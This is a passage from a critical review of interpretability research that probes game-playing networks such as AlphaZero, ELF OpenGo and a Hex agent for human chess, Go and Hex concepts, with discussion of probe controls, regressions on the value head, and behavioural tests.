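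The network's play changed over the same period. Its policy head gave all first moves roughly equal probability for about 25,000 steps, then quickly came to favour the popular openings with the king's pawn and the queen's pawn. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the paper, compared games played between checkpoints before seeing the other results. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 of their games, which he attributed to a much better grasp of piece values. The 64,000-step version then won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost 1. Kramnik thought the main difference here was king safety, since the weaker version underestimated attacks against its own king and overestimated its own attacks.

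So the concepts became decodable at about the time the play began to reflect them. This makes it less likely that the probes are picking up something irrelevant to chess, but it doesn't connect any particular concept to any particular move. The network went from nearly random to strong play in this period, and almost any measurement of it would have changed.

McGrath and colleagues also produced the plots for a network trained from different random starting weights. This is a useful check because separate training runs can produce networks that play differently. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black can reply by moving a knight to f6 or a pawn to a6, and many experts consider the two moves equally good. Of four trained networks, two assigned about 90% probability to the knight move and two assigned more than 85% to the pawn move. Such a large difference in move probabilities need not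 reflect any difference in the general chess concepts the networks encode.

### Concepts that become harder to decode

McGrath and colleagues found that scores for probes of Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms peaked in early layers and then fell instead of levelling off. (Imbalance adjusts the material count for combinations of pieces, such as two bishops.) Training strengthened this pattern. For one of the material scores, the decline in later layers appeared only after about 100,000 steps, when the network was already playing well.

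A fall like this is more informative than a plateau, because the score wouldn't drop if later blocks merely ignored the concept. Some later block must have changed the activations the probe relied on, or added so much to them that the concept became harder to extract.

One explanation is that the network uses the information and then discards it. For example, an early block might count the material, and a middle block might combine the count with king safety and other factors to estimate who is winning. The network would then no longer have to keep the count. The other explanation is that the network keeps the information but re-encodes it nonlinearly.

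A linear probe can't tell these apart, as a small example shows. Suppose an early layer holds the material difference m as a single number with mean 0. In one network, a later block deletes m. In another, a later block replaces m with two numbers, s and q. The first, s, is +1 or −1 with equal probability and has nothing to do with material, and the second is q = s × m. Nothing has been lost, because multiplying the two numbers gives m back:

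s × q = s² × m = m

But neither s nor q is correlated with m, so the best weighted sum of them gives each a weight of zero. In both networks the probe's r² falls from 1 to 0.

Some information about material must reach the last block, because the value head reads only that block and McGrath and colleagues found that the head's output depends strongly on material. That information may survive only as part of the estimate of who is winning. Imbalance, by contrast, contributes almost nothing to their prediction of the value head's output. They consider the drop in its decodability consistent with imbalance having no direct role in the evaluation, which fits the network discarding it.

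The threats term may have become harder to decode for another reason. Stockfish's formula gives bonuses for attacks on enemy pieces without calculating whether each attack works, because its search does that. A strong network could learn to assess the same threats more accurately, and its assessment would then resemble Stockfish's formula less as it improved. McGrath and colleagues describe this as the formula and the network's representation becoming less correlated as AlphaZero grows stronger. If this explanation is right, the network still represents threats in its later layers, perhaps even linearly, but that representation no longer matches Stockfish's threats term.

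The penalty on the probe's weights can also lower the score when a later layer merely spreads the same information over more activations or makes the activations smaller.

If a nonlinear probe recovered material from block 20 much better than a linear one, recoding would become the more plausible explanation, though the nonlinear probe might be doing some of the computation itself. Researchers outside DeepMind can't run this test on the same network, because McGrath and colleagues released neither its weights nor its activations, saying that sharing them would be technically infeasible.

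Several concepts about pawns stayed poorly decodable at every layer and checkpoint. These results are even harder to interpret than a fall in decodability, where the early layers at least show that this kind of probe can decode the concept. A network could represent isolated pawns, which have no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file, square by square. A sparse probe would then need to add up dozens of activations that are usually zero, as with the capturable queen in the earlier example. Or the network might not use the category, because an isolated pawn is a serious weakness only if the opponent can attack it. The input includes the locations of the pawns, and a network of AlphaZero's strength surely uses them. The low scores show only that these probes couldn't decode the categories people use to describe those locations.

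### How much the controls establish

McGrath and colleagues argue that comparisons with the input and the untrained network let them attribute changes in accuracy "solely" to changes in the network's representations. This is basically right for comparisons between checkpoints, since the positions, labels and type of probe are the same. But training also changes the size of the activations, so with this penalty, some of a rise in accuracy could reflect scale rather than content. Choosing the penalty on separate validation positions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

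They also trained probes on random labels, and these scored zero everywhere, which excludes only basic errors in the procedure.

None of the controls accounts for proxies that the network learns during training, most obviously its value estimate. In human games, the side with better mobility, a safer king and more threats is usually winning. Suppose a mobility score correlates at 0.6 with the expected result. A layer that contained the expected result and nothing else about mobility would then give a mobility probe an r² of 0.6² = 0.36. An untrained network has no useful estimate of the result, so this probe would score close to zero at step 0 and rise as the network learned to evaluate positions.

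This could partly explain why the scores for so many concepts rise together at around 32,000 steps. A good additional baseline would predict each concept from the network's value output alone and measure how much the activations improve the prediction. This would matter most for concepts that measure an advantage for one side. Whether the player is in check is much less related to who is winning, so the value estimate is less likely to explain a high score for that concept.

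McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that concept methods like theirs "only represent correlation and not causation". They preferred not to use methods that test causal claims, because those require the researcher to assume a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts affect which, and the graph might misrepresent how the network works. Their plots are strong evidence that training made many human chess concepts easier to decode, but they don't show whether AlphaZero uses any of these concepts to choose moves.

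### Go concepts in human commentary

A program can calculate a concept only if someone has defined it. Go players constantly use terms that are hard to define, such as *sente*, which roughly means having the initiative. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) instead took their labels from people's written comments on games. They collected 9,524 full-size games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games move by move. The games have 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

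Tomlin and colleagues labelled each position by whether its comment contained a given word. They did this for the 30 most common Go terms in the comments and, as a control, for 60 words that aren't Go terms. They also wrote rules that let a program find four patterns on the board: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. A wall, for instance, was defined as four adjacent stones of the same colour in a row.

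They probed two networks. One had learned by imitation from 228,000 games and reached a rating of about 1900 on a Go server. The other was ELF OpenGo, a far stronger open-source network that learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. For each term, they trained a linear probe on each layer and reported the best layer's score. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

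| Word in the comment | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Established sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repetitive capture sequence | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
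| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Separating two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Requiring an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Up | Toward the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Probes predicted Go terms significantly better than control words. They also did significantly better on the trained imitation network than on an untrained network of the same design. They scored lowest on words like "up" and "force", which also have ordinary meanings.

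The labels limit what we can conclude from these scores, because commentators often leave out the obvious and discuss things that never happened in the game. Probes for the four patterns averaged 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on the self-play one, but for the words "wall", "eye" and "cut", which also appear as patterns, no score was above 0.74. Whether these patterns are on the board is evidently easy to decode from both networks, and the poor scores for the words mostly reflect how hard it is to predict what a commentator will mention.

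High scores can also mislead. *Fuseki* means the opening, so a probe could predict the word fairly well just by detecting that the board has few stones. Pincers and *joseki* also occur mainly early in the game, so the three best scores in the table may all partly reflect the number of stones. Even the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, which Tomlin and colleagues attribute to its correlation with certain Go concepts. The comparison with the untrained network covers all the terms together, so it doesn't show how much of the *fuseki* score a stone count could explain.

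The scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.97. Some words are easier to predict from a Go position than others, which would produce a high correlation for almost any two competent networks, so this result doesn't establish that imitation and self-play lead to the same concepts. The comparison does show that these terms can be decoded from a network that never trained on human games. The self-play network scored slightly higher on most words, but this advantage is hard to attribute to self-play because the networks also differ in strength, architecture and input. For example, the self-play network receives some of the preceding positions, which could help with *ko*, a rule about repetition.

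Probes decoded the patterns best from the early layers of both networks and the words best from the later layers. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the later layers contain abstractions similar to those in the commentary. The later layers may instead mainly represent which moves are good, and reviewers may mostly write about good and bad moves. A probe could then predict "cut" because the network favours a cutting move, even if the network has no general concept of cutting. Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that either network uses the decoded information to choose its moves.

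### Chess960 and memorised patterns

The AlphaZero probes were trained and tested on positions from ordinary human games. If a probe relies on patterns typical of those games, it should do worse on positions where the patterns are less common. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start of the game. The rules and strategic principles are largely the same, but memorised openings are useless.

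They used a 270-million-parameter transformer introduced in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The model treats chess as a sequence-prediction problem and didn't learn by self-play. Without search, it plays ordinary chess at a rating of about 2750, but it is closer to amateur level at Chess960. Its input is 79 tokens that describe the position in text, followed by a move. It has 18 layers, with 1,024 activations per token.

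The concepts were six strategic themes from an existing test suite of 1,500 ordinary chess positions. For Chess960, experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each theme. Lomasov and colleagues tried three kinds of probe. The most successful looks for a direction v along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it, by minimising

λ Σ|vᵢ| + average of max(0, v·r⁻ − v·r⁺)

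Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the activations for a position with the concept and one without it. As printed, this expression is smallest when v is zero, so the direction they found must also depend on details such as where training starts and stops. The table gives this probe's accuracy in percent:

| Concept | Trained and tested on ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
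| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in probe accuracy on Chess960 as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than conceptual understanding. But in their results, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points across the six concepts and three probes. The drops ranged from 1.5 to 11.7 points, and only four of the eighteen exceeded 10. Even as a share of the original accuracy, no drop was larger than 15%.

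The probe in the table averaged 82.1% on ordinary chess and 73.9% on Chess960. If guessing gives 50%, the probe kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing on Chess960, so most of what it detects doesn't depend on standard starting positions. The other quarter may well reflect familiar configurations, such as knights that reach their outposts by the usual routes.

Some of the drop could also come from the data. With 40 positions that have a concept and 40 that don't, an accuracy of 73% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall result, though, because accuracy fell for all six concepts. Different annotators also labeled the two sets of positions, and they may have applied the themes differently.

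Probes trained on Chess960 positions averaged only 72.0%, so they did not recover the lost accuracy. We might have expected them to if the network merely encoded the concepts differently in Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. That may be right, but a shortage of training data could produce the same result. In five-fold cross-validation, each probe had 1,024 activations as input and only about 190 positions to train on.

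The study also measured probe accuracy at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. On ordinary chess, probes were most accurate in the early layers, where the best method reached about 80–85%. By layer 15, most scores had fallen to 50–65%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become increasingly "alien" as performance improves. But they tested only one network, so they compared early layers with late ones rather than weaker networks with stronger ones. The fall in accuracy also has the same competing explanations as the one in AlphaZero.

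A more specific reason for doubt is that the two better probes read only the activations of the last token, which represents the move the network chose. For a theme like advancing the a, b and c pawns, the chosen move will often be such an advance, so a probe on an early layer could recognise the theme from the move, with almost no information about the rest of the board. In deeper layers, we'd expect this token's activations to represent how good the move is rather than which move it is. Accuracy would then fall with depth even if the network had never represented the strategic concept.

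The third probe reads all 79 tokens, but it scored only 57–67% on ordinary chess. It first combines the tokens into one list of 1,024 numbers, with a single weight for each token, so it can't read one kind of information from one square and another kind from elsewhere. So its low scores are weak evidence that the rest of the network lacks the concepts. A probe trained on the chosen move alone, with no activations, would show how much of the 80–85% in the early layers comes from the move.

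## What probes show about the network's evaluation of a position

AlphaZero's value head outputs an evaluation of every position, so no probe is needed to show that the network produces one. Probes can help investigate less obvious questions, such as whether an evaluation like Stockfish's can be decoded from the network's intermediate layers and what factors make up AlphaZero's own evaluation. Determining whether the evaluation influences the choice of move requires a different kind of evidence.

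### Stockfish's total score in AlphaZero's activations

Besides the individual terms, McGrath and colleagues probed for Stockfish 8's total score, which combines them into one number. From about 64,000 training steps onward, they could predict this score from the activations after ten blocks with r² above 0.75.

It is unsurprising that probes can predict Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero's value head is trained to predict the game's result, and Stockfish's programmers designed the total score to show who is winning. Two good forecasts of the same thing will be correlated. A correlation of 0.87 between AlphaZero's own evaluation and Stockfish's score would be enough to produce an r² of about 0.75, even if the network computed nothing resembling Stockfish's formula.

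The value head's design also guarantees that some evaluation is easy to read at the end of the body. According to McGrath and colleagues, the head takes weighted sums of the activations on each square, sets negative results to zero, takes one more weighted sum and maps the result to the range from −1 to 1. This is only a little more powerful than a linear probe, so block 20 has to supply the evaluation in a simple form. A probe's success at block 10 is more informative because neither head reads that block directly. It suggests that the network has computed much of its evaluation by the halfway point.

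Part of the score may come from counting pieces, though. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, attributed 57% of the variation in the handcrafted score of a later version, Stockfish 14.1, to material. A linear probe can compute the piece counts from the raw input. Comparing the probe with a prediction from material alone would show how much more of the evaluation is present in block 10.

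### The probe's largest errors

McGrath and colleagues also examined the 0.05% of the 30,000 test positions (about 15) where the probe for the total score was furthest from Stockfish. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange.

Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen, and White can recapture with a pawn. Stockfish's evaluation function scores the pieces on the board, so it puts Black ahead by a queen, or about nine pawns. The recapture would make the material level again, so a sensible evaluation of the position would be close to zero. But a probe that gave this answer would be off by about nine pawns, because its label is Stockfish's score.

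Stockfish can use such a function because its search continues through an exchange of captures and applies the function only once the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so a path through the tree can end just before a recapture, and the value head must score that position. McGrath and colleagues hypothesise that the network therefore has to encode some minimal look-ahead. The training target probably has the same effect. The value head learns to predict the final result, and in most games White will have recaptured the queen, so treating it as lost would produce large errors.

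If this explanation is right, the probe's r² is lower partly because AlphaZero's evaluation is better suited to these positions than Stockfish's function, which supplies the probe's labels. An r² of 0.75 then doesn't mean that the network has learned only three quarters of what Stockfish's function calculates.

The outliers are weaker evidence of look-ahead. Like a mate threat, a capturable queen is a property of the current board, so an evaluation could give White a large bonus for it without representing the recapture. Selecting outliers also favours queen captures, because a pending queen capture can shift the score by nine pawns and a pending rook capture by only five. McGrath and colleagues don't report how often Black's queen can be taken in the rest of the test set. Still, a queen exchange takes up very little of a game, so 12 out of 12 is unlikely to be chance.

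The explanation is about the value head, but the probe reads block 10. A useful check would be whether the value head also scores these 12 positions as better for White than Stockfish does.

### Predicting the value head from concepts

To find out what the evaluation is made of, McGrath and colleagues reversed the direction of the regression. They used concepts to predict the output of the value head:

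v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are concept values that a program calculates from the board. The regression doesn't use the activations. Tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1 and makes each further advantage count for less. For example, if an extra pawn has a weight of 0.2, the first raises the prediction from 0 to 0.20, but the sixth raises it only from 0.76 to 0.83. This fits chess, where a player who is already far ahead gains little from another pawn.

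Pálsson and Björnsson fitted the weights on 100,000 positions by minimising the average absolute difference between v̂ and v. They say they avoided squared error because it gave piece weights that were consistently too low.

The simplest version used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, on positions where at least one of these differed. Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its value in pawns. After 128,000 training steps, these values settled close to those in chess books, which are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar 2020 DeepMind analysis of AlphaZero, which found 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

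These numbers are averages over many positions. Tang and colleagues define the value of a piece in a given position as the engine's evaluation with the piece minus its evaluation without it. They trained a model to predict these differences, as calculated with Stockfish 17. In one position, White's pawns blocked the diagonal of a black bishop on g7, and the model predicted a value of 4.5 pawns for the bishop. In another, the diagonal was open and the bishop supported an attack, and the model predicted 9.5 pawns. A model that received only the piece's type, colour and square predicted 5.4 pawns in both positions.

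We could apply this definition to AlphaZero by deleting a piece from the input and running the network again. This experiment would test directly whether the piece affects the evaluation, instead of relying on a correlation. However, the altered position may be unlike anything the network saw in training, and some deletions produce illegal positions.

McGrath and colleagues then repeated their regression with six of Stockfish's broader terms, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. The weights for material and space were the first to differ significantly from zero, at 2,000 training steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps and became substantial at around 32,000, when probes for these concepts also improved sharply. Imbalance had a small weight at 32,000 steps, but it soon fell back to about zero.

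The order is plausible and agrees with Kramnik's impression that the network learned piece values before king safety. The growth of the weights is harder to interpret because an untrained network has no useful evaluation. As its forecasts begin to range from clear losses to clear wins, the weights of all relevant concepts can grow together.

### Weights on unused concepts

A concept can have a large weight in such a regression even if the network ignores it. Suppose the value depends only on a concept A:

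V = A

A researcher who hasn't thought of A runs the regression with another concept, B, whose correlation with A is 0.8. If, for simplicity, we leave out the tanh and scale everything to mean 0 and variance 1, B gets a weight of 0.8 and r² is 0.8² = 0.64. B seems to explain most of the evaluation, but changing B while keeping A fixed would have no effect on V.

Adding A to the regression solves the problem only if the researcher can measure it exactly. Stockfish's terms are at best approximations of whatever AlphaZero computes, so suppose the researcher has a version of A that correlates with the real one at 0.9, and that its errors have nothing to do with B. The table shows the results:

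| Concepts in the regression | Weight of A | Weight of B | r² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B only | – | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Exact A and B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Approximate A and B | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.86 |

In the last row, B gets almost half as much weight as A because it helps correct errors in the approximate version. More data wouldn't remove this weight, and retraining the network from other random initializations would reproduce it. The confidence intervals that McGrath and colleagues calculated across three training runs therefore don't rule out this effect.

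Chess concepts overlap a great deal. An extra queen increases a player's material, but it also gives them more safe squares to move to, more attacks on enemy pieces and more ways to threaten the king. The weight on material is meant to measure how the evaluation changes when material increases and the other five terms stay the same. For an extra queen, this means comparing a player who has it with one who doesn't but whose pieces are just as mobile and threatening. Such pairs of positions are unusual, so the regression mostly relies on linear extrapolation from more ordinary ones.

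The early weight on space may be an example of this problem. At 2,000 steps the policy head still gave all first moves roughly equal probability, and it seems odd for such a weak network to have learned the value of safe squares in the centre. The weight could instead come from a correlation between space and a cruder feature.

A weight near zero is somewhat better evidence, because it suggests that Stockfish's imbalance term contributes little to the value head's output beyond what the other five terms predict. But the bishop pair might still affect AlphaZero's evaluation in a way that Stockfish's formula doesn't capture, for example depending on how open the position is.

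### Stockfish's handcrafted and neural evaluations

Stockfish 14.1 can evaluate a position with either its handcrafted function or a small neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson calculated both scores for 100,000 positions from data that Leela had generated, then used the handcrafted function's 13 terms to predict each score.

They measured the importance of each term by its Shapley value, which is the increase in r² from adding the term to the regression, averaged over every order in which the terms could be added. In the example above, exact A raises r² by 1 if it is added first and by 0.36 if it is added after B, so its Shapley value is 0.68. B's is 0.32, the average of 0.64 and 0. Shapley values divide the credit among overlapping concepts, so a concept that the network does not use can receive a sizable share.

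The table shows the results for eight of the terms. "Winnable" mainly scales down the score in endgames that are hard to win, such as those with opposite-coloured bishops.

| Term | Neural evaluation | Handcrafted evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
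| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The 13 Shapley values for the handcrafted evaluation add up to 1, as they should, because that score is the sum of the terms. For the neural evaluation they add up to about 0.75, but Pálsson and Björnsson write that the terms explain less than half of its variation. Shapley values for r² must add up to the r² of the full regression, so the two figures can't both describe the same regression. Either way, a weighted sum of the old terms leaves a substantial part of the neural evaluation unexplained.

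The apparent importance of a concept also depends on the measure used. "Winnable" had a smaller regression weight in the neural evaluation than in the handcrafted one, but a larger Shapley value, so the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about which evaluation relies on it more.

King safety has less than a quarter of the importance in the neural evaluation that it has in the weaker, handcrafted one. Pálsson and Björnsson collected positions where one evaluation clearly favoured White and the other clearly favoured Black. They found that the handcrafted function often overestimated attacks by a rook or queen on the enemy king, while the neural evaluation was more realistic. They conclude that the network has learned a better way to evaluate king safety. Their inspection was informal, but it shows how a network can evaluate king safety well despite a low weight or a poor probe score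 for Stockfish's measure of it.

They also trained linear probes on the neural network's input and on its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to decode from the hidden layer, but accuracy more than quadrupled for "winnable" and hardly changed for "space". "Winnable" is the second most important term in the table and "space" is one of the least important, so the gain in accuracy may reflect a concept's importance. But this compares only two concepts, and Pálsson and Björnsson, who measured importance by lost Elo points in a separate 2024 paper, concluded that probe accuracy alone is an unreliable guide to it.

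In the positions where the two evaluations disagreed, the neural evaluation was generally better at recognising forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, without search. Pálsson and Björnsson point out that a network can evidently learn to do this without a policy head, so AlphaZero's similar abilities needn't come from learning to choose moves and evaluate positions at the same time.

Search may still have helped the network acquire these abilities during training. According to *Chess AI* (2021), Stockfish's neural network learned to predict the score that the handcrafted evaluation gives after a search of moderate depth. That score would already reflect a fork that wins a rook two moves later. As with AlphaZero, the training target rewards the network for predicting what a search would find, whether or not the network calculates ahead to do so.

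### Whether the evaluation guides the move

In the full AlphaZero engine, the evaluation influences the move because the search uses the value head's scores. Within a single pass of the network, the value head's score can't affect the policy head's output, because each head takes its input from block 20 and not from the other head.

Moreover, v is one number for the current position, so by itself it can't favour one move over another. To rank moves by value, the policy head would need something like an evaluation of the position after each move. It might still use an evaluation of the current position indirectly, for example by favouring exchanges when the player is ahead, since exchanging pieces usually benefits that player. But it might also not use the activations that the value head relies on. A probe that reads an evaluation from block 10 or block 20 would succeed whether or not the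 policy head uses that evaluation.

Training both heads on a shared body encourages them to use the same features but doesn't force them to agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that AlphaZero's loss has one term for each head and none for consistency between them. They trained small AlphaZero networks on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, two games for which the correct result of every position is known. The tic-tac-toe program learned to play perfectly, yet in about 4% of all legal positions its value head confidently predicted the wrong result. In some of these, the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The errors were concentrated in positions that had rarely or never come up in training.

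To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues converted the value of the position after each move into a probability for that move, then calculated how far these probabilities were from the program's move probabilities after search. This measure exaggerates the disagreement. Suppose one of five legal moves wins, the other four lose, and the network values all five correctly. The conversion gives the winning move a probability of only 65%. A policy that always plays that move would have a disagreement score of 0.43, even though the move also has the highest value. This may explain why a version that had trained on every position still scored badly despite its nearly perfect values.

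The individual contradictions don't depend on that measure. They come from tiny networks and unusual positions, so they can't be used to estimate how often AlphaZero's heads disagree in chess. They do show that a network can find the right move even when its value head evaluates the position incorrectly. Conversely, the value head can favour a move that the policy head rejects.

Another approach is to look for evidence of the evaluation in the network's moves. Sandmann and colleagues calculated how Stockfish's scores for concepts such as king safety would change, on average, if Leela played according to the move probabilities derived from each of its layers. This measures whether the more probable moves tend to improve king safety, but it doesn't show that the network assigns them high probability for that reason, since good moves often improve several things at once. To test that, a researcher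 has to change the evaluation inside the network and see whether the move probabilities change.

In one narrow sense, the value head's output is the network's evaluation of itself. The value head learns from the results of AlphaZero's own games, so it predicts how well AlphaZero will do from a position when it plays both sides. If AlphaZero regularly failed to win a theoretically won endgame, the correct prediction would be close to a draw.

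A certain draw and a position that each side wins half the time both have a correct value of 0, so the output doesn't distinguish certainty from uncertainty about the result. It also doesn't indicate whether the forecast is reliable or whether the policy head has picked a good move.

The network might encode information about its own reliability elsewhere in its activations. One could train a probe to predict when the policy head's top move differs from the move a long search would choose. Complicated positions produce more mistakes, so the probe might only be measuring complexity. A good control would be to train a second probe to predict the same mistakes from the activations of another network of equal strength. If the first probe did no better than the second, it would have found only information about which positions are difficult in general.

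## Behavioural tests of concept use in Hex and Go

If a network uses a concept to choose its moves, it should play well in positions where the result depends on that concept. Lovering and colleagues tested this in Hex, the game for which they developed the shuffled-board control. They trained probes for nine concepts, then built positions to check whether an AlphaZero-type agent could also act on those concepts.

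### Hex and its nine concepts

Hex players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to build an unbroken chain from the top edge to the bottom, and White tries to build one from left to right. Pieces stay in place for the rest of the game. One player always completes a chain, so there are no draws. With perfect play, the first player wins.

Lovering and colleagues studied Hex agents that Andy Jones had trained on a 9×9 board. The main agent has a network with eight layers of 512 units and searches 64 nodes per move. It won 92% of the games it played first against MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on boards of this size.

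The simplest of the nine concepts is the bridge, a pair of black pieces that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells, A and B. If White plays A, Black connects the pieces by playing B, and vice versa. White can't separate the pieces, so Black can play elsewhere until White attacks the bridge.

| Concept | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | Pieces that the opponent can't separate |
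| Edge template | A piece that the opponent can't cut off from the edge |
| Ladder bottleneck | A place where the defender can keep blocking an attacker who is trying to reach the edge |
| Ladder escape | A piece further along the edge that lets the attacker break through |
| Dead cell | An empty cell that can't affect the result, whoever fills it |
| Captured cells | Empty cells that effectively belong to one player already |

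Lovering and colleagues call the first seven concepts positive because they help a player connect pieces. The last two are negative, since they identify cells that neither player should bother to fill.

### Probes and forced positions

For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards and used about 2,000 of them to train the probes. For positive examples, a program placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For negative examples, it scattered the pattern's pieces across the board. The concept was "long-term" if the pattern stood alone, and "short-term" if chains connected it to the edges, so that using it was enough to win. They trained linear probes on every layer at 21 checkpoints and scored each probe by its accuracy minus that of a probe trained on shuffled boards.

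This control is more informative here than it would be for AlphaZero's chess network, whose convolutions combine neighbouring squares even before training. The Hex network has no convolutions. Its first layer receives the board as a list of cells, and nothing in its design indicates which are neighbours. With random weights, it should therefore treat real and shuffled boards alike on average, so a consistent difference between them must come from training.

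The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. For the bridge, the program placed the pattern on the board and connected it to Black's two edges. It then ran White's pieces from White's edges to the bridge, so that White would win if Black failed to respond. After adding a few random pieces to make the position legal, it played A for White. The agent passed if it replied with B and won.

Lovering and colleagues designed their tests so that the agent could not safely take extra moves, because AlphaZero's training rewards winning regardless of the number of moves. In one self-play position, Black had three bridges and a guaranteed win, but the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. If the tests had allowed such detours, the agent could have failed them without being in danger of losing. The pass rate did fall when Lovering and colleagues removed White's connections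 to the edges.

The negative concepts needed a different test because there was no winning move to find. The agent played against itself from a board with a dead or captured cell and passed the test if it never filled that cell.

### The order of learning

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven positive concepts to win games. Probes could also decode the short-term versions with high selectivity and the long-term versions with slightly lower selectivity. The two ladder concepts had low selectivity because probes could detect them easily even on shuffled boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is because ladders occur along the edges and so have fewer possible configurations.

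Scores on the behavioural tests generally improved before scores on the probes. Lovering and colleagues measured this by recording the first checkpoint at which each score had risen 5% above its starting value. The full agent, with search, also began to pass the behavioural tests earlier than the policy head alone. They conclude that the search finds the concepts first and that the network learns them later, as it is trained to match the search's move probabilities.

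This fits the way AlphaZero learns, but it can't be the whole explanation. The search procedure doesn't learn. If it runs the same way at every checkpoint, only changes in the network can explain why the full agent improves. The network's value estimates or move probabilities must already have become more helpful to the search, even though the probes hadn't yet registered the change. In fact, the correct move began to stand out from the alternatives well before the agent reliably chose it. (Lovering and colleagues counted how often its score was more than one standard deviation above the average move's.)

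To test whether the early improvement came from learning which cells are neighbours, the researchers measured how similar the first layer's weights were for different cells. The weights for neighbouring cells became more alike about halfway through training, after the first behavioural improvements, so the network didn't begin by learning which cells are neighbours.

The delay between behaviour and decoding may also depend on the measurement method. A probe can be fairly accurate on an untrained network, which leaves it less room to improve, whereas an untrained agent should fail nearly every forced test. A 5% rise in probe accuracy therefore need not represent the same amount of learning as a 5% rise in the test pass rate.

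"Discovering the concept" also overstates what the search has to do in the bridge test. Playing B completes Black's chain and ends the game, so the search only has to try B once to find a certain win. It doesn't need to recognise the bridge as a pattern that matters elsewhere on the board.

### Short-term and long-term concepts

Probes decoded short-term concepts best from the last layers and long-term concepts best from the middle ones. Networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may require information from the whole board, which takes more layers to combine, or that they may be close to the output because they directly determine the next move. They see a similar tendency in AlphaZero's chess network, where probes decoded check from later layers than material imbalance.

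But on the short-term boards, a probe could separate positive from negative examples by decoding the network's estimate of who is winning, instead of the bridge itself. When chains connect a bridge to both of Black's edges, Black is one move from winning. The negative examples scatter the bridge's pieces, which breaks the chain, so Black usually needs more than one move to win. We expect the network's estimate to be easiest to decode near the value head. The shuffled boards wouldn't reveal this problem, because shuffling also breaks the chain. A better test would compare bridges with other connections that leave Black one move from winning.

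### What passing a test shows

The behavioural tests show that the agent can find the right move in these positions, but not that it uses the information the probe detected to do so. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no counterfactual study. For example, they didn't check whether the agent misplays boards where the probe misses the concept. Even that would show only a correlation, since an unusual board might cause both the agent and the probe to fail. Changing the relevant activations would be a more direct test.

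They also point out that every positive test could be described as "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain", so an agent that had learned only this general rule might pass all seven. They reply that performance differed somewhat between concepts, which suggests that the particular concept matters. But the patterns also differ in size and in the number of replies they require, so we'd expect some variation even from an agent with one general rule.

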